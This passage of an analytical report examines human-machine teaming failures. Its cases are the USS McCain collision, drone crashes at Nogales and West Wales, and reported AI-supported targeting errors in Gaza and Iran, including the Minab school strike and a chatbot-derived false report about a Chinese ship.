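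The Navy's timeline shows roughly how much this mattered. The ship was turning at about 0.25 degrees per second just before the shafts diverged and at 0.41 degrees per second about half a minute later. Sailors at the stern also ordered left rudder by mistake, but they gained control only after that increase, so their error cannot explain it. Sanchez remembered staring at an indicator that correctly showed the rudder at zero while the ship swung left. Displays of shaft speed were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge, but nobody noticed the mismatch for more than a minute while the crew looked for a fault in the steering.

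### What the Navy blamed and what it changed

The Navy and the NTSB agreed on most of the sequence of events but not on the cause. The Navy blamed a loss of situation awareness, breaches of the rules of navigation, and sailors who did not know their equipment well enough. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to the weak training and procedures. The NTSB also found that the touch screens' design made the crew's errors more likely.

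Plenty of evidence points to poor training. The lee helmsman and the supervisor of both stations had come from a cruiser without this system. The chief petty officer responsible for training the crew had received at most an hour of instruction, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The crew was also exhausted. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept at all the night before.

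Fatigue may well explain why somebody touched the wrong control and why nobody worked out what had happened, but not why a single touch could transfer a warship's steering in heavy traffic. Computer-assisted mode, which was already installed, required a second sailor's confirmation and would probably have protected the same tired crew from that first error. The collision was clearly a teaming failure, whatever else it was, by the test of whether a feasible change would have helped other competent operators.

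The Navy first warned every destroyer about accidental transfers of control and told captains to give steering and speed to separate sailors whenever they used the system. Sanchez had ordered that same division five minutes before the collision. The change was dangerous because it was made close to other ships, with a crew that had hardly practised it, so the Navy's rule helps only if crews divide the work early. A year later the Navy also made captains certify that their crews could transfer control. The NTSB recommended computer-assisted steering except in emergencies.

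The Navy then moved to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. In USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), Rear Admiral Bill Galinis calls the destroyers' controls "overly complex" and says that physical throttles were the top request in crews' feedback. A helmsman can feel when one of two physical levers is further forward, but the NTSB, as quoted by Task & Purpose, had found that touch-screen throttles gave the lee helmsman nothing to feel when the two settings differed.

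Physical throttles would therefore have helped with the engines, but they would not have kept the steering at the helm. Keeping it there depends on the steering mode, a clearer display of which station has control, and practice. The Navy planned to install throttles and simplified screens on new destroyers and 32 existing ones, but the work has been slow. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) describes sailors from USS Fitzgerald training on a version of the new controls that their ship would not receive until the following year. By 2025 the Navy was moving to different steering software, originally developed for aircraft carriers. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) reports that USS Delbert D. Black would be the first destroyer to use it. Sailors praised the training on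 both occasions, but a count of how often trainees lose track of who is steering would be better evidence of whether the new consoles are safer.

### A Predator B near Nogales, 2006

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. It belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, but the US Air Force flies the same type as the MQ-9 Reaper. An employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying the drone from a ground station at an Army airfield.

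The station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew from the first, and a border agent worked the camera from the second. Each had a "condition lever" with three positions, whose effect depended on what the console was controlling:

| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Iris opens wider |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Iris locked |
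| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Iris narrows |

If the first console froze, the pilot could move control of the aircraft to the second, which the camera operator used. The pilot first had to push the second console's lever forward, because the camera operator usually left it in the middle. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) reports that the first console locked up soon after 3 a.m. and the pilot switched without using the checklist or moving the lever. The lever had been locking the camera's iris, but after the switch it shut off the fuel.

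When control moved to the second console, the pilot's understanding of the aircraft no longer matched its actual state. The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display was blank because camera operators did not normally use flight data. Engine warnings appeared on a lower screen among several other warnings, in no order of priority, and the alarm sounded the same for every fault. A technician in the room heard the alarm and thought the satellite link had dropped, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*.

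The pilot then suspected that the second console had frozen too, and deliberately cut the radio link. The drone was programmed to respond to a lost link by climbing to 15,000 feet and circling until contact returned, which would have gained time if the engine had been running. But the engine had stopped, so the drone glided down until hills or the horizon blocked the signal. It could not reopen the fuel valve by itself. The pilot's former instructor came in shortly afterwards and saw that the levers were in the wrong position, but the aircraft was already too low to reach by radio. It hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

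The NTSB listed the failure to follow the checklist first in its probable cause. The pilot admitted being in a hurry and not matching the levers, so the initial mistake could be described as a skipped step rather than a false belief. The false belief came afterwards and contributed more to the accident. The second console was working, and the NTSB concluded that a pilot who quickly diagnosed the stopped engine should have been able to restart it.

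This pilot's experience on the older Predator A, whose consoles had no such levers to match, may have been a disadvantage. *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007) reports that the pilot had 519 hours on that aircraft and only 27 on the Predator B. An instructor was also supposed to be in the room, because the pilot had not finished the training. But the NTSB knew of a very similar case from July 2004, in which a Coast Guard crew flying a related General Atomics drone switched positions and cut off the fuel, though they managed to restart the engine. Two crews making the same mistake with the same kind of lever in less than two years is a strong reason to change the lever, and the company did propose to block any transfer while the two consoles' levers were in different positions. In October 2007 the NTSB was still waiting for the details it needed to evaluate the change.

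### Watchkeeper

On 16 October 2014, WK031, a Watchkeeper surveillance drone that Thales built for the British Army, crashed while a civilian crew was landing it at West Wales Airport. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* gives the official finding that the system registered a landing while the drone was still in the air and pitched it into the ground.

WK031's computer registered a landing that had not happened, so this was not mode confusion, and a clearer display alone could not have fixed the problem. A display of "landed" would have matched the computer's state but not the aircraft's. It would have helped only if the crew had time to compare it with another source, such as the aircraft's height, and a command that could still stop the manoeuvre. In the last seconds of an approach, better landing logic is a more promising remedy than a more attentive operator.

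Criticism of the Watchkeeper drone has covered both technical faults and the demands on its crews. Another Watchkeeper crashed at Boscombe Down in 2015, and in Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability 'not true'* the UK's military safety chief attributes two crashes to bad weather and software flaws. After two more losses in early 2017, Janes reported that inquiries had found shortfalls in the flight-control system and in cold-weather operation. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for giving its crews too much complexity to handle.

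If the manufacturer and the ministry did not fully understand the system, its operators were unlikely to learn from the manual how it actually worked. Incomplete understanding also limits the state-machine search for mode confusion, because a designer's mistaken model of the machine may omit the transition that causes the crash.

### Three kinds of trap

The accidents differ in how far the operator was wrong about the machine, and in what might have shown the error in time.

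| Accident | Control logic | Operator's belief | When the two diverged | What might have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCain, steering | One station could take control alone | The helm was steering, then steering had failed | 5:20:39, when the lee helm took control | A prominent display of the station in control |
| McCain, engines | A transfer unlinked the throttles | One throttle still slowed both shafts | During the transfer, with visible effect from 5:22:07 | Physical levers, or the shaft-speed displays |
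| Nogales | A lever for the camera became a fuel control | The engine was running | When the second console took control | A distinct alarm for a stopped engine |
| Watchkeeper WK031 | The computer acted on a registered landing | Not part of the reported finding | On final approach, between computer and aircraft | A check of the landing signal against height |

On the McCain, the screens named the station in control, and on the Predator, an alarm sounded, so "silent" is slightly too strong a word for these mode changes. As with the toy drone, announcing a mode change helps only if the operator notices. A message in small green type, or a tone that a dozen lesser faults also trigger, may meet a design requirement and still not inform a busy operator of the change.

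Controls that change their function caused trouble in both accidents, most of all when control moved from one console to another. When a console takes control, it applies whatever settings it already has. The lever on the drone's second console was set to "fuel off". The McCain's lee helm was set to a centred rudder, and the stern station was set to 33 degrees of left rudder, which its helmsman had not checked. A rule that blocks a transfer until the settings match, like the one General Atomics proposed, would have prevented the problems with the drone's lever and the stern station's rudder. In battle, however, the rule could delay a ship that has lost its bridge and needs its steering back immediately, so a warship would still need a way to override it.

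The emergency procedures made matters worse because both crews had misread the emergency. Each had a quick remedy within reach, a red button on the destroyer and a lever for the drone. Instead, the destroyer's crew gave control to the stern station and the drone's crew gave it to the autopilot, both of which were further away. This is the reverse of the usual handover problem. A procedure that begins with "check which station has control" or "check the engine" takes a few seconds and guards against giving up control of a machine that still works.

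### What an inquiry can date and what it cannot count

The McCain's records showed to the second when steering was transferred, and that the rudder obeyed its commands, but not who caused the transfer. The NTSB thought that someone at the lee helm had probably started it, but the sailors involved all denied touching a control that could have moved the steering. Miller and colleagues report that the Navy never determined exactly what happened, and concluded only that a member of the watch must have done it. Investigators depended on interviews weeks later with sailors who faced punishment to learn what the crew had believed, although the helmsman's call of "loss of steering" is good evidence of what he thought at the time.

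An investigation of one collision cannot show how often the same confusion had occurred before without causing harm. The McCain's system had been in use on destroyers since 2011 without a major accident. Accidental transfers may have been very rare, or they may have been common, with crews in open water correcting them within a minute and forgetting about them. In its own review, the Navy called the weaknesses in shifting steering and thrust "known vulnerabilities", which suggests that someone had encountered or foreseen them. Yet the Navy's system for tracking problems with major ship equipment contained no report mentioning the console until about 2018, well after the collision.

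The Nogales investigation came a little closer to establishing a rate because it had the Coast Guard's near miss and a count of nine console lockups in the preceding three months, two of them before take-off on the accident flight. To judge how dangerous the lever was, an investigator would also need to know how many lockups led a pilot to switch consoles in flight, and how often a pilot who had left the lever in the middle noticed in time to push it forward.

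## Reports on AI-supported intelligence and targeting in Gaza and the Iran war

Neither Israel nor the United States has published logs from the AI systems that helped its forces choose targets in Gaza and Iran. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists, who usually relied on anonymous officers and officials. These sources often describe people accepting a machine's output after very little checking, which sounds like automation bias but could have other causes. The data may have been out of date, commanders may have chosen to accept a certain error rate, staff may have had too many targets to check, or a report may not have shown where its claims came from.

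### Lavender in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, described software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the software used machine learning on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find people with similar features, such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

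Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were right. The officers said the army then let them act on the list without examining the data behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The wrong names included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who happened to share a militant's name.

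The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied that it was a list of people the army may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military has thus confirmed that Lavender exists and that analysts use it. The 20-second reviews, the 10% error rate and the figure of 37,000 come from unnamed officers, and the military disputes their account of the practice.

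If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants. This figure does not measure how many people the army killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and its strikes also killed people who were not on it.

An officer who approved a wrong name after 20 seconds may not have shown automation bias, because in this account the army had measured the software's accuracy and decided that 90% was enough. The army had also decided that the review was for confirming that the target was a man. An officer who did this carefully for every target would have followed the procedure and still approved nearly all the wrong names.

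The confidence threshold that commanders accepted may therefore explain more of the errors than the officers' haste. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people marked depended on where the army set this threshold. In a hypothetical example, a strict threshold marks 10,000 people, 500 of them (5%) wrongly. A lower threshold adds another 10,000 people, 1,500 of them (15%) wrongly. The longer list is still 90% right, but it contains 2,000 mistakes. A careful review that caught half of them would leave 1,000, twice as many as the strict threshold produced with no review.

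Workload is a weaker explanation for the 20-second reviews than it might seem. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or about a month for 26 officers working eight hours a day. An army at war could probably have found 26 officers, so the short reviews look more like a choice than a necessity. This assumes that the files contained information a ten-minute review would have revealed.

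Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two of the officers said the limit early in the war was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, while the military says it assesses each strike individually. Under such a limit, even correctly labeling the target as a militant would not have protected the other people in the house.

Automation bias may still have affected the commanders themselves. The 90% figure came from a single sample taken early in the war, so it could not show how accurate the list was after the army changed the threshold for including someone, or after people fled their homes and exchanged phones. If commanders kept relying on that figure without taking a new sample, they trusted the software more than their evidence justified.

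### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System combines satellite and drone images, radar data, other sensor readings and intelligence reports on one platform. Machine-learning software analyses this material first and flags objects of interest, and an analyst then confirms or rejects each label. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, armed forces want this because one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day's satellite images from the commercial operator Maxar. CSIS describes the confirmation step as quick and straightforward, which suits counting trucks better than deciding what a building is used for.

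Maven also helps staff assemble and vet lists of proposed targets, though commanders decide what to strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven supported almost all of these strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece that cites Reuters.

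Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude did not directly create targets, but worked with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the model as one part of a much larger system. None of these accounts shows that Claude proposed the school in Minab as a target.

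Maven's image recognition has a poor reputation, partly because of Pentagon data from 2024 that Air Force Times still quotes. In that data, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the current software, and they have little bearing on Minab, where the reported error was in a years-old database entry.

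### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, attributes the strike to at least two alleged US missiles. It notes that by June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, but had said that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

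Few other facts are official. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that in March an unnamed official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and a formal investigation had begun. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In late June he still said he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

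The investigation seemed close to publication several times. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, said it was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). According to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, the findings were submitted to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. In July, twenty-five senators sent a letter asking for the findings (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings*, 2026).

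In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would hold the report back until after the 3 November elections. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), published by Crust News, a site openly hostile to the administration, summarises that story. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

The number of dead also remains in dispute.

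| Source | Dead | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, as relayed by Crust News | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
| O'Connor | 156 | Includes 120 children |
| Airwars, updated in October | At least 157 | Mostly children |
| OPB, March | At least 165 | None given |
| Senators' letter, July | About 175 | About 120 children |
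| Bloomberg Government, May | About 180 | None given |
| Iranian state media, as relayed by Egypt Independent | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

The widest gap is between two Iranian sources, whose counts of children differ by 48. The prosecutor's count is easier to check because it lists a role for every victim, and most later counts are close to it. But when the Associated Press published its reconstruction in July, it could not establish a complete list of the dead or how many munitions had hit the school.

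### How a school stayed on the target list

The fullest account of the causes comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials involved in the unpublished review. It reaches many readers second-hand, through articles such as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, and The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Together they give this sequence:

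1. By 2017, new walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the Revolutionary Guard compound.
2. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
3. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database.
4. Staff reviewed the site several more times, but nobody corrected its entry.
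5. Before the war, Hegseth's Pentagon cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one.
6. In February 2026, Central Command used Maven to do in minutes the work on target lists that had once taken hours. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

The target database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, according to The Decoder. On the fourth step, a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine states more specifically that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target after the analyst's warning.

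The dates raise a question about the explanation that the imagery was out of date. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, so it dated from about 2019. By then the walls had been up for two years and the pitch was visible from space. If these dates are right, even the old picture should have shown a school. Perhaps it was too blurred, or perhaps reviewers read the database's label and barely looked at the picture. If they relied on the label, they deferred to a record made by other people, a mistake very similar to automation bias that can happen without AI.

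Early reports attributed little or none of the error to AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. A Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Former officials and others told Semafor much the same, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Sources later told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was among the causes. Erfan's headline puts more blame on AI than the newsletter's text, which also lists outdated intelligence and the staff cuts as causes.

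The early and late reports can both be right, because software can miss an error it did not create. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into operations at unprecedented speed and scale, and left fewer opportunities to verify it.

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. If they skipped their own check for that reason, they made an error of omission. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be accurate, since the staff may have relied on Maven for a check that nobody had assigned to it.

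Misunderstanding what the software checks can greatly distort an estimate of risk. Suppose 2% of the entries on a target list are wrong. If software flags 80% of wrong entries and no valid ones, an entry without a flag has about a 0.4% chance of being wrong. If the software does not look for such errors, the chance is still 2%. With these numbers, staff who took the lack of a flag from Maven as a sign that a target was sound would have underestimated the risk about fivefold.

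There is a good argument that AI was not the main cause. The wrong entry went uncorrected for seven years, through several reviews, most of them presumably done without the pressure of a war. Slower work by people had not corrected it, so it is doubtful that more time on the eve of the war would have helped without a new source of information. Such information was easy to find. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school had a website and had been online for years.

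Workload and policy better explain why nobody checked. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, which is about 17 hours each for ten people or a week without sleep for one. ProPublica reports that Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality" had led to the dissolution of the civilian-protection mission, so the shortage of reviewers resulted from a decision made well before the first strike.

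Central Command may also have skipped vetting, an optional step under US doctrine in which specialists check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the paper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism.

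The best-supported explanation is therefore that stale data and disconnected systems caused the wrong entry, and that the pace of the campaign and the staff cuts caused the failure to catch it. Overreliance on AI is a plausible contributor, but the only public evidence for it is a few unnamed officials' descriptions of what their colleagues expected. Showing the age of the latest image beside each target might have helped even under the same pressure, because a reviewer with one minute could have sent the oldest entries back.

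### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a US intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board it. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Other outlets' reports, including an agency story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), relied on CNN and added no new sources.

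CNN had four sources and named none of them. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to its questions, and Central Command did not immediately answer the news agency. The US military has therefore neither confirmed nor denied the incident in these reports. The most detailed summary, Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives these steps:

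1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, which began to prepare an interception.
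5. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
6. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

The error got past every stage except the boarding. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war", but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

This is the strongest of the three cases for automation bias, at least in the analyst's part. Officials later found the mistake by examining the intelligence behind the report, so evidence against the chatbot's answer probably existed when the analyst accepted it. *The Dangers of Overreliance* (Clark, 2025), a commentary by a former special operations intelligence officer, had warned of the general danger the previous summer. CNN's sources do not establish whether the analyst had time to read the manifest, or whether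 the chatbot had shown the source of each claim.

The officers who acted on the report made a different mistake. The report looked like an ordinary intelligence product, and they may not have known that its main finding came from a chatbot. If they did not know, they were trusting the analyst and the institution, and their error is better described as poor sourcing than as automation bias. A human analyst who wrote the same false sentence in the same format would probably have misled them just as easily.

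Using AI for the second step made this worse, because rewriting an answer as a formal report can remove signs of doubt, such as a vague source or a clumsy phrase, without testing whether the answer is true. A rule requiring each claim to link to the original document, with a mark on anything a chatbot inferred, would have helped the officers see what the finding was based on. CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so command policy was also a cause. Nobody has suggested that stale data contributed.

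### Evidence that would separate the causes

Journalists obtain review times more often than any other figure, but these times prove little on their own because a short review is compatible with all the rival explanations. Concerns about human review are still reasonable. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available to review each target was "exceedingly small".

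The table sets out which records could tell them apart.

| Record | Finding that would suggest automation bias | Finding that would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Review times, with the length of the queue | Reviews are short even when few targets are waiting | Reviews shorten only when the queue grows: workload |
| Log of the files each reviewer opened | The reviewer could have opened contrary evidence, or did, and approved anyway | The system held no contrary evidence: stale data |
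| Override log, compared with known errors | Reviewers pass a machine's errors more often than a human colleague's | Reviewers pass both equally often: workload or policy |
| Written orders and score thresholds | Orders required a check that the reviewer skipped | Orders waived the check or accepted the error rate: command policy |
| Drafts and chatbot transcripts | The analyst saw the chatbot's sources and did not read them | Readers could not see that a chatbot was involved: poor sourcing |

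The most useful record for Lavender would show how the threshold changed over time and the results of any samples taken after the first. For Minab, it would be the log showing whether anyone requested vetting and which files the last reviewer opened. For the ship, if someone kept the chatbot transcript, a few minutes with it might be enough to establish the analyst's role.

The override log has to be compared with known errors because a low override rate is ambiguous. If the software is right 99% of the time, a good reviewer will reject about one recommendation in a hundred, but a careless reviewer could reject just as many and pick the wrong ones. Even the comparison with a human colleague works only if the software's errors and the colleague's are equally hard to spot.

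### When a second machine check is independent

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Erfan. Central Command is therefore responding with more AI to a failure that officials partly blamed on overreliance on AI. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir has also begun to emphasise civilian protection in its marketing, so the company has a commercial interest in the idea that better software is the remedy.

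The idea may still be sound, because software can compare thousands of entries with other records before a war begins, which Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist could not do. How much this helps depends on whether the second check is independent of the first, meaning that an error that gets past the first is no more likely than any other error to get past the second.

Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 wrong ones, and that each of two checks catches 80% of the errors it can detect. The first check leaves four. If the second is independent, it leaves an average of 0.8. But if three of the four come from an old database entry that both checks treat as true, the second can catch only the other one, and an average of 3.2 errors remain. Further checks that relied on the same entry would still leave at least three.

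The data a check uses therefore matters more than whether it runs on a different model. The next table compares some possible checks, based on what journalists have reported about Minab.

| Second check | What it shares with the first | Likely result at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads the target file | Data and method | Passes the school, unless the file's dates or contents raise doubts |
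| Another company's model reads the same file | Data | Much the same |
| Software searches other intelligence databases | Little, if someone has connected them | Finds the analyst's note from 2019 |
| Software examines a recent satellite image | Perhaps the image-recognition method | Could find the walls and the pitch |
| Software searches public maps and websites | Very little | Could find the school |

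Some targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times favour the last of these, with a person examining any anomaly the software finds. But public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could register a false school at a missile site, so a match should prompt a closer look, not automatic removal from the list.

A human check is not necessarily independent. An analyst who reads Maven's summary of a target relies on the same database as Maven. Officials were able to stop the boarding of the Chinese ship because they went back to the original intelligence. A checker who knows the first verdict is also less independent, and a language model given that verdict in its instructions may be swayed by it, as a person can be.

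False alarms are another problem. In the example, 980 valid targets and four wrong ones reach the second check. If the check wrongly flags 5% of the valid targets, it produces 49 false alarms and about three correct flags, so roughly one flag in 16 is right. Staff who have minutes to finish a list will soon learn to dismiss the flags. A rule to hold each flagged target until someone has consulted a separate source would prevent this, but it would slow the campaign, and commanders adopted Maven partly for its speed.

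The new function could also lead staff to check less themselves. Some had reportedly relied on Maven to find stale intelligence even before it had a function for doing so. The absence of a flag is now better evidence that the intelligence is correct, but only for the kinds of error the function can detect. Staff could see those limits if the display listed the databases the software had searched and the date of the newest image.

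Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Without such assessments, he argued, armed forces cannot tell whether their tools make things better or worse. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) attempts an assessment from outside the military by comparing strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's introduction. Central Command could also test the recheck before it strikes anything, by planting known errors in practice lists, such as a closed base or a barracks that has become a clinic, and counting how many get past each check alone and how many get past both. If each check alone misses 20% of the errors, about 4% should get past both, provided the checks are independent for errors of that kind. If close to 20% get past both, the second check adds almost nothing.

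## How incidents are recorded and their causes coded

The Royal Air Force (RAF) board that investigated the Tornado shootdown of March 2003 had data from the aircraft's flight recorder and interviews with British and American personnel. It also exchanged information freely with parallel US Army investigations. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) lists eight contributory factors that the board found, including Patriot's rules for recognising missiles and the aircraft's route. The Ministry of Defence issued a summary in May 2004, The Times and The Register wrote about the case that year, and Brookings retold it in 2022. An editor then used the three articles to create an entry in a public database of AI incidents. The entry's description gives one factor, that the Americans acted on their system's recommendation.

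### Mishap classes and two kinds of investigation

The US military grades mishaps by the harm they cause. *DODI 6055.07* (2011), the Department of Defense-wide instruction, covers the classes, notification deadlines and safety investigation procedures. Under the thresholds for fiscal year 2020, a mishap was Class A if it caused a death, a permanent total disability, the destruction of an aircraft or at least $2.5 million in damage. Class B started at $600,000, Class C at $60,000 and Class D at $25,000, and each also had its own level of injury.

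A mishap's class affects how thoroughly it is investigated and whether it appears in headline statistics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, for instance, cites the rate of Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, which generally rose between 2020 and 2024.

But a mishap's class is a poor guide to how the person and the machine failed. The cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles because of the same mistaken belief. One destroyed a jet, which is Class A damage, while the other missed and on its own would have been a near miss with no class.

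A serious mishap often leads to two investigations. A safety investigation looks for causes so that the service can prevent a repeat. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use statements given under that promise to punish anyone. This protection, known as safety privilege, also covers the investigators' analysis. A separate legal investigation takes its own testimony, can support discipline or lawsuits, and usually produces the report that the public sees. The Department of the Air Force has one instruction for investigating and reporting all its safety events. The Marine Corps runs its safety investigations alongside separate administrative investigations, which follow the Navy's legal manual.

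Both investigations can use factual evidence such as logs and wreckage, but the operator may give each a different account of what they were thinking. An officer who approved a target without looking at the second image has good reason to admit it only to the safety investigators. Outside researchers who code public reports therefore have better evidence of what operators did than of what they believed, although many teaming failures depend on those beliefs.

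In friendly fire cases, Pentagon policy calls for the commander responsible for the region to order a legal investigation, so the confidential investigation may play a smaller part than in other incidents, or none.

In Britain, service inquiries have replaced boards of inquiry like the one that examined the Tornado. The Defence Safety Authority convenes them after serious accidents, and the Ministry of Defence publishes many of the reports with sensitive passages removed. Their purpose is to prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame. The RAF board took a similar approach and found no fault with the American soldiers who fired.

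### Near misses, lessons and civilian harm

An event that harms nobody is recorded only if someone chooses to report it. Each US service has a way for its members to report hazards and near misses, and British military aircrew file occurrence reports. The Tornado case shows why the absence of a report is hard to interpret. A British Rapier missile unit regularly checked the IFF replies of aircraft leaving the base, and it logged no fault with the Tornado. McCarthy considers several explanations. The unit may never have checked the aircraft, may have failed to note that it did not reply, or may have had an IFF fault of its own. The log would look the same in each of these cases, and also if the Tornado's IFF had been working at take-off.

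Lessons-learned systems collect observations from exercises and operations, including those in which nothing failed. The Pentagon's main one is the Joint Lessons Learned Information System. These systems are useful only if their contents reach the people who write manuals and train crews, and the test results on Patriot's classification errors did not reach them.

Civilian-harm assessments are a separate process, in which assessors decide whether a US operation more likely than not harmed civilians, under a 2023 Pentagon instruction. Assessors could answer that question for the Minab school without establishing whether any reviewer had opened the file on the target.

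One event can therefore leave records in several systems or in none. The aborted boarding of the Chinese ship injured no one and damaged nothing, so it has no mishap class and there was no civilian harm to report. Unless someone wrote it up as a near miss or a lesson, the only durable public record may be a news report based on four unnamed sources.

### The fields that would reveal a teaming failure

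A mishap record normally gives the date, place, equipment, unit, damage and injuries, and includes a narrative. Details of how the operator and the machine worked together tend to be in the narrative or in logs held elsewhere, if logs were kept. The table lists the fields an investigator would need and what public accounts of the Tornado shootdown provide.

| Field | What it would help to establish | Public accounts of the Tornado shootdown |
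|---|---|---|
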